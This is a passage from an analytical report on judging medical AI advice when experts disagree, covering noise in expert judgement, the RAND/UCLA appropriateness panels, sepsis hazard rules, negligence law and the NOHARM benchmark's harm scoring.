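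That is a much larger role for patients than Wennberg's examples suggest. But the study measured overall use of care, and a single operation such as tonsillectomy could depend far more on local opinion. Some of the patient's share is also unwarranted, since a previous doctor may have led a person to expect frequent tests. And some of the place's share is warranted, because a hospital with skilled heart surgeons has good reason to operate more.

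Doctors also change how they practice when they move. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (2018), David Molitor followed American cardiologists who moved to regions with different habits. Within a year, they had closed 60–80% of the gap between their old region's practice and the new one's. So if an overseer asks five doctors from one hospital and they agree, they may agree largely because they work in the same place. Agreement among five doctors from different hospitals would be better evidence.

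Some doctors defend variation as a sign of skill. For *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation*, Sartori, Watsjold and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency doctors at a Philadelphia children's hospital. Doctors there admitted children with asthma at very different rates, even after adjustment for severity. The doctors interviewed said they considered more than the child's breathing. One felt much better about sending a child home if the parents had managed asthma for years and knew when to come back. The researchers call this adaptive expertise and argue that it should produce less uniform decisions.

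This explains well why one doctor treats two children differently. It explains less well why two doctors in the same department admit at different rates over many children, since confident and anxious families should be spread fairly evenly between them. Doctors who work different shifts may see different families, though, and the severity score may miss something. Some of the other influences in the interviews also have little to do with the child. One doctor might reassess a child early and send them home because a shift was ending. Another suspected that decisions at night were quicker and used less information.

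The interviews can't show whether doctors with high admission rates were protecting children or filling beds. They do suggest that using the average as a standard is risky. When the researchers showed the doctors a chart of the whole group's admission rates, several wanted to be nearer the middle, even though they had just given reasons for departing from usual practice. One said, "I don't need to be an extreme." If an overseer shows experts how far they are from their colleagues, the experts may start to agree more without making better decisions.

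### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Experts differ even when they judge the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide this variation into three parts. Suppose three doctors score the danger of three AI recommendations from 0 to 10.

| | Recommendation 1 | Recommendation 2 | Recommendation 3 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
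| Doctor B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Doctor C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

*Level noise* is the difference between the doctors' averages. Doctor C scores one point above the group overall, and Doctor A one point below.

*Pattern noise* is the disagreement that remains after allowing for each doctor's strictness. Doctor A usually scores a point below the group, so the expected scores for the three recommendations are 2, 4 and 6. The actual scores were 2, 5 and 5, so Doctor A found the second recommendation more worrying than expected and the third less worrying.

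*Occasion noise* is the difference between one doctor's answers to the same case at different times. If Doctor A scored the third recommendation again next month and gave it 7, the original 5 would reflect that particular day more, and Doctor A's opinions less, than we had assumed. With only one score per doctor and case, we can't distinguish occasion noise from pattern noise.

The parts add up as variances, which are averages of squared differences:

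total noise = level noise + stable pattern noise + occasion noise

In the table, the total is 1.33, of which level noise contributes 0.67 and the other two together contribute 0.67.

An overseer can reduce level noise by subtracting each doctor's usual strictness, and occasion noise by asking the same doctor twice. Stable pattern noise needs more care, because Doctor A may be relaxed about the third recommendation either from a blind spot or from long experience with such patients. Averaging in more doctors would dilute useful knowledge as well as blind spots, so it is worth asking Doctor A for the reason first.

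An AI system can be consistent and still be wrong. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) note in a review of unwarranted variation that AI seemed to offer a way out of this variation, because an algorithm would give the same answer every time. Hornsey's health officer also supplied one opinion for a whole district, and replacing him changed the number of operations tenfold. A hospital that relies on one AI system could see a similar change when the developer updates it.

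### Physicians grading a chatbot

HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test chatbots. Physicians read a chatbot's reply and mark whether it meets a written criterion, such as whether it asks for information it needs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

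The researchers then asked where the variation in the marks came from. Differences in the physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of it, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the other 81.8%, which the researchers identify as pattern and occasion noise.

Four-fifths overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies. A rough calculation from their figures can separate the two. For a yes-or-no mark, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree about it. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting differences in the physicians' general strictness, pattern and occasion noise make up about 59% of the total, which is still the largest part. The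 other 23 percentage points or so of the remainder reflect differences between replies that physicians tended to agree on.

Nobody knows how much of the unexplained disagreement is occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20–40%, based on how often pathologists changed their own diagnoses of atypia. That comparison is shaky because atypia is unusually hard to diagnose.

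The clearest influence they found was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations as lacking context or containing an ambiguous question, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer.

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
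| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because the physicians were grading replies rather than choosing treatments. If they all know that the evidence is unclear, they can easily agree on whether a chatbot admitted this and still disagree about what they would prescribe. So this result doesn't show that experts agree on treatment when there is no evidence.

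The effect of missing information is also limited, since the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The reported comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria either, and physicians may find it harder to judge whether a chatbot asked for enough context than whether it recommended an ambulance. Still, filling in missing facts takes little effort, and an overseer can try it before recruiting more experts.

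The researchers had little success predicting which replies would divide physicians. A model that used features such as the length of the reply ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. For now, the overseer has to ask at least two people to find out whether they disagree.

These results look very different from those of Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists differed mainly in how strict they were. One likely reason is that the psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy from 1 to 5, which leaves plenty of room for a personal standard, while the HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to a specific criterion. Another likely reason is that one unusual psychiatrist out of three has a large effect on the results. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed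 the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The physicians may also have had personal standards that the 2.4% figure misses. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about tone will look average overall. When the researchers allowed physicians to differ in how they applied each criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% first attributed to the criteria. That would be about 8% of the total, over three times the 2.4% for general strictness. Expert C, who was strict about one particular quality, would be an example of this kind of difference.

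### Unequal skill and differing values

Doctors who consistently disagree may want different things, or some of them may be better at the job. It is hard to tell which from their decisions alone.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have pneumonia. One radiologist reads their chest X-rays, diagnoses pneumonia in 120 patients, and misses 10 who have it. A colleague diagnoses it in 160. If the colleague is equally skilled but more afraid of missing a case, they should miss fewer than 10, perhaps only five. If the colleague misses 20, caution can't be the whole explanation. They have missed more cases and wrongly diagnosed more patients, and so must be worse at reading the X-rays.

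In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) applied this reasoning to radiologists in the health system for American veterans. Patients there saw whichever radiologist was available, so assignment was close to random. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient was diagnosed with pneumonia soon after a radiologist had found none. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, which suggests that their skill differed. In the researchers' model, skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

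The radiologists seemed to regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones, who were less sure of their readings, had good reason to be more cautious and diagnose it more often. Making everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm, because the weaker readers would miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues found that training would work better than a uniform rule. An AI system that diagnoses pneumonia less often than most radiologists may be reckless, or it may be accurate enough to need fewer false alarms. An overseer can only tell which by checking how many cases it misses.

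In other decisions, the experts have similar facts but weigh them differently. For *Variability of the impact of adverse events on physicians' decision making* (2014), Cozmuta, Merkel and colleagues surveyed 118 physicians at a rheumatology conference about two treatments for vasculitis, a dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. Two trials had found the treatments equally effective, with similar overall rates of harm. The physicians all considered the same imaginary patient and repeatedly picked which of five side effects would most influence their choice of treatment. The researchers converted these picks into importance scores for 23 side effects, with the scores adding up to 100.

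Physicians' scores for cancer ranged from 0.1 to 13.1, and their scores for a serious infusion reaction ranged from 0.1 to 13.7. They agreed closely only on mild problems such as skin rashes. Physicians who saw more vasculitis patients didn't weigh the five side effects the researchers examined any differently, so experience doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Age was related to some scores, with older physicians giving more weight to infections.

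Cozmuta and colleagues present this as a difference in how much side effects matter to physicians. But the survey asked physicians to consider both how severe and how likely each one was. A physician who gave cancer a low score may have cared less about it, or may have thought that the lower doses used today rarely cause it. Only the first is a difference in values. To tell these apart, an overseer can ask experts to predict what each option would do before asking which they would choose. If their predictions match but their choices differ, they disagree about values, and the patient's values should usually decide.

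### Five causes of disagreement

Experts can disagree for several reasons at once. In the Imperial sepsis simulation, the doses probably varied partly because evidence was lacking. But each doctor gave only one initial dose per patient, so occasion noise could also have contributed, and some doctors may have been better at the task.

An overseer can learn more about why experts disagree by changing how they answer. Letting them ask for more facts shows whether they lack information, and asking them for predictions separates differences in values from differences in beliefs. Unequal skill is harder to detect because the overseer needs cases with known outcomes. The overseer can then decide how much an AI system's departure from expert opinion should count against the system.

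| Cause | How to recognise it | What it means for unusual AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An expert changes their answer when the same case comes back, or answers vary with workload and time of day. | One expert's objection is weak evidence of danger. Compare the advice with several independent answers, and ask any expert who consistently objects for their reasons. |
| Missing information | Experts ask for the same missing facts, and agree more once they have them. | Give the facts to both the experts and the AI system, then ask again. Be suspicious of confident advice that ignored the gap. |
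| Unequal skill | On cases with known outcomes, some experts make fewer errors of every kind. | Give the most accurate experts more weight than the majority. If they side with the AI system, its advice deserves a closer look. |
| Differing values | Experts predict similar outcomes but choose different options, and give the same reasons each time. | Ask the patient. The same advice may suit one patient and not another, and a larger panel won't settle it. |
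| Absent evidence | Experts predict different outcomes, and no good study shows who is right. Guidelines give weak recommendations or leave the choice open. | Being unusual is only a weak sign of danger. Check for harms that experts can recognise, and test the advice against outcomes before relying on it. |

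## Defining unsafe without agreeing on what is best

Without good evidence, an overseer can still ask experts what they would rule out. Doctors mostly agreed on which doses were dangerous in the Imperial sepsis cases, but the researchers had written those cases. An overseer needs a limit that also works for cases that nobody wrote in advance. The overseer could base this limit on ratings by an expert panel, hazard rules borrowed from engineering, or the tests that courts apply to doctors who depart from majority practice.

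### The RAND/UCLA panel

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to know how many patients had unnecessary operations or missed ones they needed. Clinical trials rarely covered the full range of patients, so the researchers combined trial evidence with expert judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the procedure.

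A treatment is "appropriate" if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, ignoring cost. Two experts can agree that a treatment is appropriate even if they prefer different treatments.

1. Researchers review the evidence, including weaker studies where there are no trials, and send the same review to every panel member.
2. Doctors and researchers write a list of "indications". Each describes a type of patient in enough detail that the same answer should suit everyone who fits. An example from heart surgery begins with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries and a low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to over 3,000, and more than 2,000 is hard to manage.
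3. Panel members, often nine of them, rate the treatment for each indication at home. A 1 means that the expected harm greatly outweighs the benefit, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the member can't judge.
4. The members meet for a day or two. Each sees their own ratings beside the spread of the group's. If they find that they have been picturing different patients, they can split the indication in two. They then rate everything again, individually. The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the aim is to clear up misunderstandings and leave real disagreements standing.
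5. The organisers take the median rating and check for disagreement. On a nine-member panel, the usual rule is that members disagree if at least three give a rating of 1–3 and at least three give 7–9.

If the panel doesn't disagree, a treatment with a median rating of 1–3 is classified as inappropriate and one with a median of 7–9 as appropriate. All other treatments are classified as "uncertain".

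| Panel | Ratings, in order | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | Inappropriate |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| C | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| D | 1, 1, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Appropriate |

Panel B's median of 5 would make the treatment "uncertain" even without the disagreement rule. The rule changes the result for Panel C, where a median of 3 would otherwise have meant "inappropriate". Panel D shows a weakness in the method, because the result is "appropriate" even though two of the nine members think the treatment does far more harm than good. Those two may be mistaken, or they may know of a complication that the others have never seen. An overseer who uses the method to catch danger should ask for the reason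 behind every rating of 1, whatever the median.

A rating of "uncertain" doesn't mean a treatment is unsafe. Four members of Panel B may distrust an excellent treatment, or four may like a dangerous one. An American imaging committee, for example, publishes a score of 5 and the label "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)" when most members' ratings deviate from the median, according to Penn Medicine's *Appropriateness rating*. Much of ordinary sepsis care would probably get the same label.

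A panel may rate a treatment "inappropriate" without judging it unsafe. For example, it may give a hysterectomy that rating because the doctor hasn't yet tested a sample of the womb lining or tried drugs, even though the patient may need the operation later. A median rating of 1 or 2 on the panel's nine-point scale is closer to a judgement that harm clearly exceeds benefit. The NOHARM benchmark, a test of AI medical advice, uses the same scale.

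### Do separate panels rule out the same things?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the whole method three times in parallel. They randomly drew three nine-member panels from one list of experts on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three more from a list of hysterectomy experts. The heart panels also rated whether treatments were "necessary", meaning that a treatment is appropriate, has a reasonable chance of bringing more than a small benefit, and would be improper not to offer.

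| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

After accounting for chance, the heart panels agreed much more on what doctors must offer than on what they shouldn't do. These results count against the idea that experts agree more easily on what to avoid.

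Part of the gap comes from the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement because one answer is rare. Judging by the figures, each heart panel ruled out the procedure in only about 5 or 6% of the scenarios. Even so, when one panel ruled it out, another did the same only a little more than half the time, compared with almost 90% agreement when one called it necessary. Rarity can't explain the hysterectomy result at all, because chance agreement there was only about 54%, again judging by the figures.

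When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate varied twofold depending on the panel. They concluded that the criteria can help compare groups of patients but shouldn't direct an individual's care by themselves. A later review co-written by Shekelle, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable, but it also concerns overuse and underuse of surgery.

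This evidence is compatible with the 93% agreement on the sepsis cases if experts recognise extreme danger but disagree about where "inappropriate" begins. One panel can easily give a median rating of 3 where another gives a 4. An overseer could therefore convene two panels, rule out only what both reject, and send anything that only one rejects for closer review.

Where the border falls also depends on who is on the panel. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest. Single-specialty panels approve more than mixed ones. It would make sense for a panel on sepsis doses to include heart and kidney specialists, who see some of the damage that fluid and vasopressors do.

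Later trials give some reason to trust panels that had little evidence. In 1984, a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes, when only one randomised trial existed. Researchers completed six more over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, those trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. But those indications covered only about 30% of the operations performed, so the ratings that applied to most operations remained untested.

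The early RAND studies also found that regions where doctors performed a procedure more often didn't generally have a larger share of inappropriate cases. Doctors in Britain performed a seventh as many heart procedures as doctors in the United States, yet a study found both gross overuse and gross underuse in Britain. How far a hospital or an AI system departs from the average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of its advice is harmful.

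### Hazard rules for sepsis

A panel would struggle to rate every sepsis dose. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so a list covering just 80 types of patient would have 2,000 entries. A list of hazard rules is much shorter because it describes only the combinations to avoid.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) wrote four such rules in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used AMLAS, a safety engineering method that links each danger in the wider system to a requirement the AI model must meet. The dangers were too little or too much of each drug, and the team drew them from clinical experts and the research literature. They then turned each danger into a scenario that a computer can find in patient records.

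The rules use two pressures, both measured in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients, and contained 984,269 points at which doctors could have changed the doses.

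| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe action | Times the condition arose | How often doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B. Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. Fluid withheld | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
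| D. Too much fluid | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres already accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe actions than the doctors had taken for hazards A, B and D, but the difference for hazard C was not significant. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds.

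The system had originally learned from a reward for keeping patients alive for 90 days. The researchers then retrained it, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the training records had taken one of the four unsafe actions. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change its recommendations.

| | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2% of all decision points) |
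| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) |

The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, but retraining helped only modestly, removing fewer than 6% of the original system's unsafe recommendations. A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it, so an overseer who wants a firm limit needs a separate filter that checks every recommendation against the rules before anyone acts on it.

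A filter works well for overdoses because it can cap the dose. It is harder to apply to hazards A and C. If the AI recommends no treatment for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, blocking that advice still leaves the patient untreated. The filter would have to either call a doctor or supply a dose, and experts disagree about what the dose should be.

The table of hazards also gives reason to doubt the rules themselves. Festor and colleagues call these decisions "obviously" dangerous, yet doctors left very low pressure untreated more than half the time. The untreated patients had less organ failure, so the researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data may also include some dying patients, although the team tried to exclude people whose doctors had stopped active treatment. In hazard B, a few patients with bleeding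 around the brain may have needed unusually high pressure.

So either doctors often do something unsafe, or the rule classifies some reasonable decisions as unsafe. The study can't show which is true, because it didn't assess patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions. The rule against too much vasopressor has firmer support, since doctors rarely broke it. Before imposing any hazard rule, an overseer should have experts read the full notes for a sample of cases in which doctors broke it.

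The researchers acknowledge that four rules aren't enough. They list other hazards that a finished system should cover, such as giving large amounts of fluid quickly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

### What the law requires of an unusual choice

Courts regularly have to judge a doctor's unusual treatment without deciding which treatment is best. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases that define the English approach.

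In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctors had not given him relaxant drugs or held him down. Accepted practice varied at the time, and the court did not find them negligent. Under the resulting test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion, even a minority, accepts the practice as proper.

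*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added the requirement that expert opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis, and that experts who defend a risky practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits. The case concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate him (put a breathing tube into his windpipe). The doctor won because the court found the professional judgement reasonable. But judges have since used the same reasoning against doctors who failed to use an available diagnostic test when there was a small chance of serious harm.

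Pennsylvania has a similar rule, the "two schools of thought" doctrine. It grew out of a 1922 case, quoted in *Jones v. Chidester*, in which the jury had in effect decided which of two respected surgical methods was safer and better, when it should have decided whether the surgeons were negligent. *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* states the principle that a lay jury shouldn't have to choose between respected bodies of medical opinion when each has a reasonable following.

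In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a case about a surgeon's use of a tourniquet, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that when competent medical authority is divided, a doctor isn't liable for choosing a treatment that a "considerable number" of respected professionals advocate. According to LexPlug's *Gala v. Hamilton*, a 1998 decision held that the doctor can prove that support through expert witnesses alone, without published studies. But an opinion in that case adds that one person's beliefs don't make a school of thought if nobody else has adopted them.

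Instead of "considerable number", other American courts have used support from a "respectable minority" or the standard of a "reasonable and prudent doctor", according to the law review article *Panacea or Pandora's Box*.

These tests are less strict than a RAND/UCLA panel. On Panel C, five of nine experts thought the treatment did more harm than good. If the three who favoured it represent a wider group whose reasons are logical, a doctor who used it would have a good defence in either country.

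### When no doctor supports the AI's choice

An AI system can recommend something that no body of doctors has advocated. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* gives the example of a cancer drug combination that leading specialists would find counterintuitive, and notes that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* are hard to apply to advice whose reasons people may not understand.

The AI can't supply the missing support itself. In July 2026, a UK legal taskforce published a statement on harm from AI. Stevens & Bolton describe it as guidance that doesn't bind courts. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the statement is clear that an AI has no legal personality, and responsibility for the decision stays with the clinician. So a thousand hospitals running the same system would not amount to a school of thought unless their doctors had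 come to support its advice.

Berz gets round this by suggesting that doctors could support relying on a particular system for a defined purpose without having approved each of its recommendations. An endorsement from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, would be evidence of such support. But she doesn't think an endorsement justifies blind reliance. The doctor would still have to stay within the system's intended use and weigh its advice against the other evidence about the patient. When the stakes are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its advice, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

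An unusual AI recommendation probably can't meet the *Bolam* test, however good its logic, if neither the treatment nor the system has support. *Bolitho* doesn't help, because it lets a court reject a practice that has supporters but doesn't protect one that has none. Pennsylvania's rule also depends on how many supporters a practice has. The "reasonable and prudent doctor" standard might allow more unusual advice, since its wording doesn't require supporters. Failing these tests doesn't automatically make the doctor liable, because the patient must still prove that negligence caused the harm.

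Ignoring AI can also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, without a logical reason, declines to use a system that is effective at finding tumours. Clyde & Co expect *Bolam* to remain central in such cases too.

Patients may never hear about an unusual option. In English and Scottish law, doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* describes a 2023 ruling, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, that doctors need not mention options they judge unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. A doctor could easily find such support for rejecting an AI recommendation that nobody else favours.

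### What each limit lets through

| | Appropriateness panel | Hazard rules | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Experts from several specialties, in advance | Clinicians and engineers, in advance | A court, after harm, with help from expert witnesses |
| Slow harms | Easy to miss, because members rate one decision at a time | Missed unless a rule tracks the running total | Hard to prove, because many decisions contribute |
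| Harms of omission | Covered if the panel also rates necessity | Covered if someone writes a rule for them | Covered, if the patient can prove what proper care would have achieved |
| Unforeseen hazards | Missed | Missed | Usually excused, if nobody could have known of the risk |
| A new but better treatment | Probably uncertain until evidence arrives | Allowed if it breaks no rule | Unprotected until enough doctors support it or the system behind it |

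Slow harm is a particular problem for AI advice that repeats every hour. Under hazard D, a patient who is already overloaded can't receive more than 240 ml of fluid an hour. An AI that recommended 200 ml every hour would never break this rule, but the patient would receive another 4.8 litres a day. An overseer can prevent this by adding a limit on the daily total.

None of the three would have identified the starch solutions of the 2000s as unsafe before the trials. Most experts on a panel would probably have rated them appropriate, nobody would have written a rule against them, and many responsible doctors used them. A limit based on expert opinion can only cover harms that some expert already suspects, so the overseer still has to monitor outcomes after approving the advice.

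The limits differ most over a new treatment. If an AI recommended adding vasopressin much earlier than doctors usually do, as the system in the OVISS study did, the four hazard rules wouldn't normally stop it. A panel would probably call the recommendation uncertain, because pooled trials haven't shown whether vasopressin saves lives. In court, the doctor would need colleagues who support adding it that early, or who support relying on the system.

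Hazard rules leave the most room for improvement, but they would also allow a new treatment that causes harm in a way nobody has listed. It makes sense to use them to block the clearest dangers and then ask a panel about unusual advice that gets through. If the panel is uncertain, the overseer can escalate the case to a second reviewer. Fitch and colleagues propose letting doctors depart from a panel's recommendation if they write down why. The same condition would suit an overseer who approves unusual AI advice, and later reviewers could use the written reasons to see which departures recur.

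## Scoring an AI system when the graders disagree

On contested questions, an AI system can be scored by how often it recommends something that experts consider harmful or leaves out something they consider essential. Other differences don't count against it. This is fairer than scoring the system by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matches what experts chose, because good doctors would often have low concordance too.

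*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of medical advice that works this way. The paper's latest version, from July 2026, includes a randomised study of doctors using AI.

### Rating 4,249 possible actions

The 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. In one, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, referring her urgently to an allergist, and trying the drug again only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

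To score such answers, they needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight AI models for good and bad suggestions, and merged the 17,278 replies into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings.

They used the same 1 to 9 scale as a RAND/UCLA panel, but added levels of harm. A 9 means the patient could suffer severe harm if the doctor doesn't take the action, an 8 means moderate harm and a 7 means mild harm. A 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm, a 2 means moderate harm and a 3 means mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 are equivocal and have no harm level.

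A harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe. Otherwise the researchers lower it by one level.

| Ratings of an action | If the AI recommends it | If the AI leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | No harm | Severe harm |
| 9, 9, 8 | No harm | Moderate harm |
| 5, 5, 6 | No harm | No harm |
| 1, 1, 2 | Moderate harm | No harm |
| 1, 1, 1 | Severe harm | No harm |

The physicians could also mark actions as acceptable alternatives. If two antibiotics are equally suitable, a system that recommends one is not penalized for omitting the other. With these alternatives and the equivocal band, two quite different plans can both have no recorded harm.

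The overall score, F1, combines precision (how much of what the system recommended was right) with recall (how much of what it should have recommended it did):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Severe harms have a weight of 24 in this score, moderate harms 8 and mild harms 1, so a single dissenting physician can cut the weight of an error by two-thirds, from 24 to 8. Equivocal actions also have some weight, so a plan padded with them may score slightly worse even though none counts as a harm. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the systems. An overseer can't use the weights to judge how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm.

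### Most severe errors were omissions

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing can only cause harm by omission, so the 37% figure is also the share of cases that contained an action all three physicians considered essential. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed an essential action in roughly half of the cases that had one. Averaging over all 100 cases makes that failure look smaller.

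Some of the omissions may not matter much. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, and the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues accept that it may be unfair to call these errors if a doctor would add the missing steps anyway. The omissions would be dangerous mainly for someone who treated the AI's plan as complete.

The researchers also tested 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored the plans against the same ratings. Physicians scored somewhat higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Those who used it scored higher still, though they may have differed in skill from those who didn't, or faced easier cases.

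Even with help, the physicians scored below the leading AI models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The researchers calculated that a plan combining the physician's own ideas with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either the physician or the AI as the physician had used it.

Wu and colleagues see this as unrealised potential, but it may partly reflect the scoring, which rewards a complete written plan. A physician who always tells patients when to come back may not write it down. The study also measured plans, not patients' outcomes, so it can't show how many of the missing suggestions would have prevented harm.

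### What the 95.5% agreement leaves out

The physicians' ratings agreed for 95.5% of actions, but Wu and colleagues count three ratings as agreeing if they lie within two points of one another. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore agree, although one physician expects mild harm from leaving the action out and another expects severe harm. So the 95.5% doesn't show that the physicians agreed far more than the psychiatrists or the physiotherapists did.

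The agreement figure also covers only actions that the panel rated as appropriate or inappropriate. It excludes equivocal actions, where most of the disagreement is likely to be. For example, if the panel's verdict is the median, an action with ratings of 2, 5 and 8 is equivocal. It doesn't lower the figure, even though one physician thinks the action is dangerous and another thinks omitting it is.

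Contested cases were also unlikely to enter the test. Three physicians searched random samples of 4,356 consultations for significant cases with enough detail, and found 149. Specialists then reviewed these, and a case could enter only if all its reviewers approved both it and the recommendations. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. Missing information was the clearest influence on disagreement in HealthBench, so adding missing details probably made the ratings more uniform.

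These choices are sensible for a test of clear errors, but they mean that a system with a severe harm rate of 3% on NOHARM could do much worse on consultations that specialists disagree about.

Requiring unanimity creates a further problem in fields with less consensus. Wu and colleagues adopted the rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and have the most weight in the score. But suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations that deserve a 1, and each physician independently recognises the danger with the same probability.

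| Chance that each physician gives a 1 | All three give a 1 | At least two do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86 | 99 | 100 |
| 70% | 34 | 78 | 97 |

The advice is equally dangerous in both rows, but the unanimity rule makes the system look less than half as harmful in the field where experts are less sure. Counting every recommendation that worries at least one physician would avoid this but produce many false alarms. An overseer can report all three counts to show how much the harm rate depends on the rule. When the counts are far apart, no single rate is very reliable.

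On a similar test of sepsis doses, where most ratings would probably fall between 4 and 6, almost any AI system would have a low harm rate because the panel couldn't say which doses were harmful. So the overseer should also report how much of a system's advice falls in the equivocal band.

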